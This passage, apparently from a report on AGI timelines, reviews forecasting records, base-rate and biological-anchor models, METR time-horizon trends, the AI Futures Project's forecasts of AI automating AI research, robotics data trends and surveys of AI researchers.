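Both groups did badly on the Olympiad question. A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a squared gap of 0.95, where the worst possible is 1. However, the same improvement in language models drove the outcomes of all four questions, so they are not independent tests.

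A separate contest, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, had similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by the widest margin. The AI experts' forecasts improved by the second year, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the most accurate.

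The forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in clean energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

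Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to outperform the trend rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted in 2017 that political experts had been less accurate than crude extrapolation in an earlier study.

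### A survey that was mostly right

By 2025 some people had learned to expect fast progress. Around the start of that year, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through its readers and social media, to forecast AI progress by the end of December. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
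| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, given how far the scores moved. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. Their forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not project the existing trend forward, and that others expected companies to avoid publicising a model's skill at hacking.

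Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

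The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold in a year. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

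The respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. General doubt about AI therefore cannot explain why they underestimated revenue, and a typical member of the public would presumably have guessed even lower.

### Robots and self-driving cars

The record for physical machines is very different. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that leading executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the list and does not count a car that needs remote helpers as fully self-driving. A more lenient judge might give the executives some credit, but would still find most of the predictions years too early.

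More recent promises have fared no better. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said its robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. A month later the plan was to double the fleet, which Brooks puts at about 60 cars. Tesla also aimed to be operating in six more cities by the end of December, but was operating in none of them. The chief executive of a humanoid robot company has predicted that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be roughly 13 million robots, more than twice the number of industrial robots now working in factories worldwide.

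Brooks published his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that before 2028 no company would deploy a robot that could carry a parcel from a van through the customer's front door, or one that could help an elderly person wash and get out of bed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked both as correct in July 2026, 18 months before the deadline, because he saw no progress towards either.

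Overall, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic. For instance, he had hoped to see a conversational agent with a long memory on sale by 2025, and he does not think today's language models qualify. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would build on research already published. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

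Brooks's record is good, but the format of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it stays correct even if the event never happens. The scorecard shows that Brooks resisted the hype, but it doesn't show that he can predict when things will happen. He also scores his own predictions and runs a company that makes a rival kind of robot.

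The clearest challenge to Brooks's record is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would be able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere in part of a major city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" about eight years before that date. He does not count the prediction as failed, because people still help the cars remotely, though nobody sits at the wheel. In July he also ruled out driverless taxis in 50 big American cities before 2028, assuming that Waymo would have reached ten by the end of 2026. By the autumn Waymo was expanding to 15, so the prediction is still likely to hold but is less certain than it seemed in July.

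In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames bad forecasts on people who confuse different stages of a technology's progress. He says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and wide deployment has its own timescale. This plausibly explains why executives who saw a car drive itself around a test route expected to sell it soon afterwards. It fits software less well. A company can offer a better language model to millions of people the day it is ready, because they already own the computers and phones they need. That may be why the revenue forecasts were too low.

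### From near dates to distant ones

Since about 2021, progress on mental tasks with clear scores has tended to come sooner than forecasters expected, and progress on physical tasks such as manual work, driving and housework has tended to come later. The date of AGI in the LEAP sense depends on the first kind of task, while the date of HLMI depends on both.

Correcting a new forecast by the size of past errors is risky because forecasters learn from those errors too. Someone who added a large margin to the 2025 survey's median forecasts because of the missed benchmark forecasts of 2022 would have been wrong about FrontierMath and even more wrong about SWE-bench.

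Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 answered questions and beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about whether high scores bring AI close to doing people's jobs, and another year of accurate score forecasts would not settle that.

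Small errors about the pace of progress also cause larger errors in the dates of more distant events. If progress is 1.5 times faster than a forecaster thinks, an event expected in three years will arrive in two, a year early. The experts in the 2016 survey put HLMI about 40 years away, and the same error would make that date 13 years too late. A trend that holds for two years may also break down over 40, so the simple rule that beat individual forecasters in the tournament is little help over that span.

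Armstrong and Sotala add that people become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2060 may never find out. People's answers to such distant questions are correspondingly unstable. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave "advanced AI" an even chance by 2060, yet in a survey shortly afterwards they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. But Hadshar found inconsistencies even within that survey. In it, 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070.

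The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of those experts answered. If Bostrom has not said so, both groups will score almost perfectly, and the result will be very weak evidence of which group understood AI better.

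## Forecasting from base rates, computing power and trends

Some forecasters try to calculate when AGI will arrive instead of relying on judgement. They start from how long people have been trying to build it, how much computing power a mind might need, or how fast AI systems have been improving. Each calculation still contains guesses, but readers can identify them, change one, and see how much the predicted date changes.

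### Laplace's rule

The simplest calculation uses only the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build general machine intelligence. It comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day any value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and calculating the proportion of sunrises.

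Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, for no more money. Every year since 1956, when AI research began, counts as a failed attempt. After *n* failures, the probability of success within the next *k* years is

$$P = \frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

After 70 years of failure, this gives a 1/72, or about 1.4%, chance of success in the next year, and a 10/81, or about 12%, chance in the next ten. The chance reaches 50% over the next 71 years.

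The rule is far too optimistic about the early years. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson argues that today's figures are too high as well, since they start from the same assumption. The results also depend on what counts as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt, rather than each year, the chance for the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

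### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution is to start from a lower probability for the first year. If that probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failures, is

$$p = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The number *v* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson prefers 1. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. The table shows the formula's estimates after 70 years of failure.

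| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

To choose the starting probability, Davidson looked at broadly similar achievements. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientists had deliberately pursued, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered inventions that changed work as much as AGI would, which appear less than once a century. He calls all these comparisons weak, but he used them to arrive at a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

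Counting years treats 1957 and 2027 as equal attempts, although far more people now work on AI, with far larger computers. Davidson therefore also measured attempts by growth in total research work and in computing power. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he used research work and 15% when he used computing power. The last two are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly, so many attempts would fall within a few years. After combining these methods and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

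By this calculation, the long record of failure gives sceptics little support. With a starting probability of 1 in 300, 70 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. According to Davidson, the failures alone cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who does so must think that, even in 1956, it was reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

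Critics can object that research proceeds in stages, so the chance of success should vary between attempts. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities than his own model for the first decades, but after that the results were within a factor of two of his, because the multi-step models assume nothing about how many steps remain.

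This method deliberately leaves out knowledge of the remaining steps to AGI, which forecasters should use if they have it. Davidson compares the forecaster to someone isolated since 1956 who receives only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the amount of computing power, and whether AGI has arrived. In 2021 he thought leaving out other evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, because the isolated person would not know that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The estimate is best used as a starting point. It is also hard to score, because an 8% forecast of AGI by 2036 will look reasonable if AGI has not arrived by then, even if the method is bad.

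### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asks how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, and when somebody will be able to afford it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ of them. The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate the computation needed.** Nobody knows this, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology. Some start from the computing power of a human brain and vary the length of the tasks the system has to learn, from seconds to years. Another estimates the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra gave each comparison a weight.
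2. **Project computing power.** This depends on how much companies are willing to spend and how quickly the price of computation falls.
3. **Project better methods.** Improved algorithms get the same result from less computation. Multiplying this gain by the growth in computing power gives the growth in "effective compute".
4. **Read off the date.** AI arrives when the effective compute available reaches the amount needed.

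If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the date is

$$\text{date} = 2020 + \frac{\log(C/10^{23})}{\log g}$$

where *C* is the computation needed. Suppose it is 10³⁵, a trillion times as much as GPT-3 used. With growth of 3.6 times a year, the date is about 2042. With growth of 10.7 times a year, it is about 2032. Cotra's full model is more complicated, because it combines the different comparisons and lets growth slow down.

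Her original median was in the early 2050s, but by 2022 she had brought it forward to 2040. These dates are for "transformative AI", which would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, so they are not directly comparable with forecasts of AGI. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2032 and still think growth on this scale would take much longer.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. The comparison comes from John Crox's analysis of Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research.

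| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Most of her error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she said she had spent the least time on. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal that researchers cannot measure directly. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 program was an easy one.

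When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The result shows how much a single input can matter. It does not count as a successful forecast, because he already knew which inputs had been wrong and nobody has yet built AGI to confirm the amount of computation. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts, which was far too confident given how little she knew about one of its main inputs.

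The comparisons with biology seem to have mattered less. Astral Codex Ten notes that the date hardly changes if the forecaster keeps only the most plausible comparison, a human brain learning tasks that last hours to days. The very high and very low estimates largely cancel out.

A deeper objection is that computing power is useless without the right design, as Winfield argued when he compared it to marble for a cathedral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. So far, larger computers and steady improvements to existing methods have produced more progress than this objection would lead us to expect. But nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing power is enough for general intelligence. Holden Karnofsky replied on the blog Cold Takes that Cotra's method is better at setting limits on the date than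 at identifying it.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. Their best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.
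2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. Researchers fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. They repeat the process with newer models and calculate how long the time horizon takes to double.

The curve in the third step has the form

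$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two figures imply that β is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks. If the curve held at very high reliability, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

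A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It has since grown faster. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling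 time had fallen to 3.6 months.

To extrapolate from a horizon *H₀* to a longer one, *H₁*, a forecaster multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time, *d*:

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_1}{H_0}\right)$$

A one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, is 4.2 times as long as a one-week horizon of about 40 working hours, or 2.06 doublings.

| Target, starting from one working week | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
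|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.06 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.64 | 20 months | 40 months |

From a November 2026 start, models would reach a horizon of one working year in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. The starting point is presumably a 50% horizon, so those models would still fail at half the tasks of that length.

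Recent extrapolations have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November horizon of a working week is about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his own projections of existing trends to the end of 2026 were also too low.

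### Whether time horizons measure real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and a result that a computer can check, and none requires knowledge of earlier conversations or an old code base. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

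The November update included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success may take months to appear and people may disagree about it.

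*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models for research. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than estimates based on METR's measure.

If that ratio stayed constant, it would mean only a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would reach any given horizon about 18 months after the benchmark at the faster rate, or three years after it at the slower one. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, the delay will get longer each year, and the benchmark will become a poor guide to when models can do a researcher's job. A few months of data from one company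 are not enough to establish that trend.

METR's measure mainly covers software. METR reports similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A field where models have a horizon 100 times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if its horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

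A set of tasks can also measure horizons only up to a limit, because if a model completes nearly all of them, researchers cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100. METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks added in November raise the limit, but long tasks are expensive to time. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others.

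The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in the horizon as models passed through that range may reflect the tasks rather than the models. However, the horizon has kept growing quickly at lengths where Fithian finds that difficulty rises steadily.

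METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the past data much better than a straight line. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but acknowledges that an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, also looks exponential at first. The data therefore cannot show how long the trend will last.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI will automate AI research, and what happens afterwards. Its model uses three milestones:

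- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that the company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

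In its original form, the model starts with METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimates how much effective compute that horizon requires, and projects when a company will have that much. In the model, AI also speeds up research, so progress accelerates as automation increases.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge two serious weaknesses in this method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any horizon would be enough. In the extrapolation above, choosing a horizon of a working year instead of a month moves the forecast 13 months later, even at the faster rate.

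Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be quicker than the last. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after that took 10% less time, models would reach a horizon of a working year after 16 months, instead of the 20 months it would take if the doubling time stayed constant. The difference is much larger for longer tasks. The horizon would become infinite after 36 months if doubling times kept shrinking this way, which would never happen with a constant doubling time.

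In August the group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the speed-up factor minus one. If AI now made engineers twice as fast and that number doubled every six months, they would be three times as fast after six months and five times as fast after a year. The group prefers this method but still has to decide how large a speed-up would count as an Automated Coder.

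The forecasts first moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, but December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November all the forecasters in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

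The main reason for the November change was METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Before the investigation, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

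Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI coders do not directly increase, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to

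$$\sqrt{\text{research work} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With no extra computing power, tripling this takes nine times as much research work. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times for researchers, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

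Lifland and colleagues used several methods to calculate a new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July to September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
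| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence before reaching its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check how strongly it supports those conclusions. METR thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

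Keeping only the runs that match a surprising result also assumes that the model is basically sound and just had the wrong settings. If the model is missing something important, the remaining runs could match the November speed-up for the wrong reason and still give a bad forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecast for 2027 depends mostly on whether AI's research judgement will soon catch up with its coding. METR's staff rejected every test that the models designed, and the models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work struggled to pick out the main findings. But AI may not need a good researcher's judgement to speed up research greatly, since it can carry out many more of the experiments that people choose.

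### Whether similar trends exist for robots

The closest equivalent for robots is Generalist AI's error curve for GEN-0, which falls as training data grows. The company found the same kind of curve for all 16 groups of tasks it tested, including packing fast food and building with LEGO. Success rates reached 99% in some cases when GEN-0 was also trained on a large amount of task-specific data.

To convert this curve into a date, we have to assume how quickly data will accumulate. At the pace the company reported in 2025, its dataset would nearly triple in a year. With the exponent of 0.1 from the earlier example, that would reduce the prediction error by only about 10%, and halving the error at that constant pace would take more than 500 years. Companies therefore need to collect data at a rapidly growing rate, find a cheaper source such as video, or learn more from each hour of data.

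Model size may matter more for robots than for language. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from extra data, a problem that researchers had seen in language models only at around ten million parameters. Generalist AI connects this with Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skill may need a larger model before it can develop. The seven-billion-parameter version kept improving, and it is only a tenth the size of the language model behind Centaur, so the need for a larger model is not a serious obstacle by itself. However, a robot's model has to respond within a fraction of a second, which limits its size.

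Prediction error is very different from a time horizon. To measure a horizon for robots, researchers would have to time people on a fixed set of chores and give the same chores to each new generation of robots. Long demonstrations are not a substitute. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a worker can treat each one separately. By the same rule, the Dyna Robotics robot that folded 850 napkins in 24 hours did a task of less than two minutes 850 times.

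A simple calculation shows what such a trend would require. If a chore consists of steps that take a person *s* seconds each, and the robot completes each step with probability *p* and cannot recover from mistakes, its 50% horizon is

$$H = s \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step takes ten seconds, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps has a horizon of about 11 minutes, and one that succeeds at 99.9% has a horizon of almost two hours. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so doubling the horizon every seven months would require halving the error rate every seven months. A robot that learned to correct its mistakes could progress faster.

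If AI automates mental work first, the delay before it can do physical work depends partly on what is holding robots back. The case for a short delay is that robots mostly lack the right software. People can already do many chores by steering robots remotely, so the bodies are often good enough, and AI systems could work on better control policies in large numbers and around the clock. They could also design better hands and improve simulations so that robots need fewer human demonstrations.

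The case for a long delay is that experiments with robots run in real time. If robotics followed Cotra's formula for algorithms, with the number of robots in place of computing power, a hundred times as much research work would make progress only ten times as fast. More robots would speed up some experiments, since a thousand one-minute trials take about 17 hours on one robot but ten minutes on 100. But adding robots would not make it possible to find out in a week whether a hand will last for five years. Brooks's estimate that an idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration comes from a time when people did all the research. Automating research could shorten the thinking more than the testing and building.

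The length of the delay also depends on the milestone. HLMI and full automation of labour depend only on what machines could do, but replacing human workers would also require enough robots. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025. If the number of new robots doubled every year, it would take about 11 years to reach a billion a year.

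## What surveys of experts say

Researchers have also asked experts directly for dates. Experts can consider factors that the models leave out, such as how much of a job consists of tasks nobody has written down. But few experts have a worked-out forecast ready, and small changes in a question can move their answers by decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

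AI Impacts has since run three surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, which are both stricter standards.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

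Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 they also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) invited people who had published the year before in any of six conferences and journals. The organisers reached about 18,500 working email addresses and offered each person $50. About 15% replied. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the people who replied had unusual opinions and found none that would change the results much.

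Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This gives some reassurance that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most respondents were experts in building AI who had not studied the question they were answering.

Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, and some already look outdated. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI has since solved some open problems in mathematics. Researchers asked the same questions today might well give earlier dates for HLMI too.

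Experts also disagree much more than the single date of 2047 suggests. The organisers got that date by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2030, and another that it won't arrive this century. Their average is a 50% chance from 2030 onwards, which neither believes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting the spread of opinion. A quarter of experts gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

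### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, although the two are nearly the same event. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents the HLMI question and a different 774 the full automation question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about the future. They must have thought about it differently because of the questions they were asked.

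The order of the questions may be part of the reason. People in the full automation group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a plumber at work will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Also, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

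It is hard to say which group gave the better answer. Thinking about specific jobs can correct an overconfident first impression, but someone who looks for the most difficult job in the economy may add several decades merely because they struggle to imagine a machine doing it. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, but some may still have been thinking about how slowly employers adopt new machines.

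In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same speed, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, and much sooner than the 93 years they gave for full automation.

The 69-year gap between the two forecasts, 2047 and 2116, suggests that most researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. The gap is sometimes read as a forecast that physical work will take 69 years longer to automate than mental work, which can't be right because both definitions include physical work. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' view of when machines will be able to do everything should also quote 2116.

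### Years and probabilities

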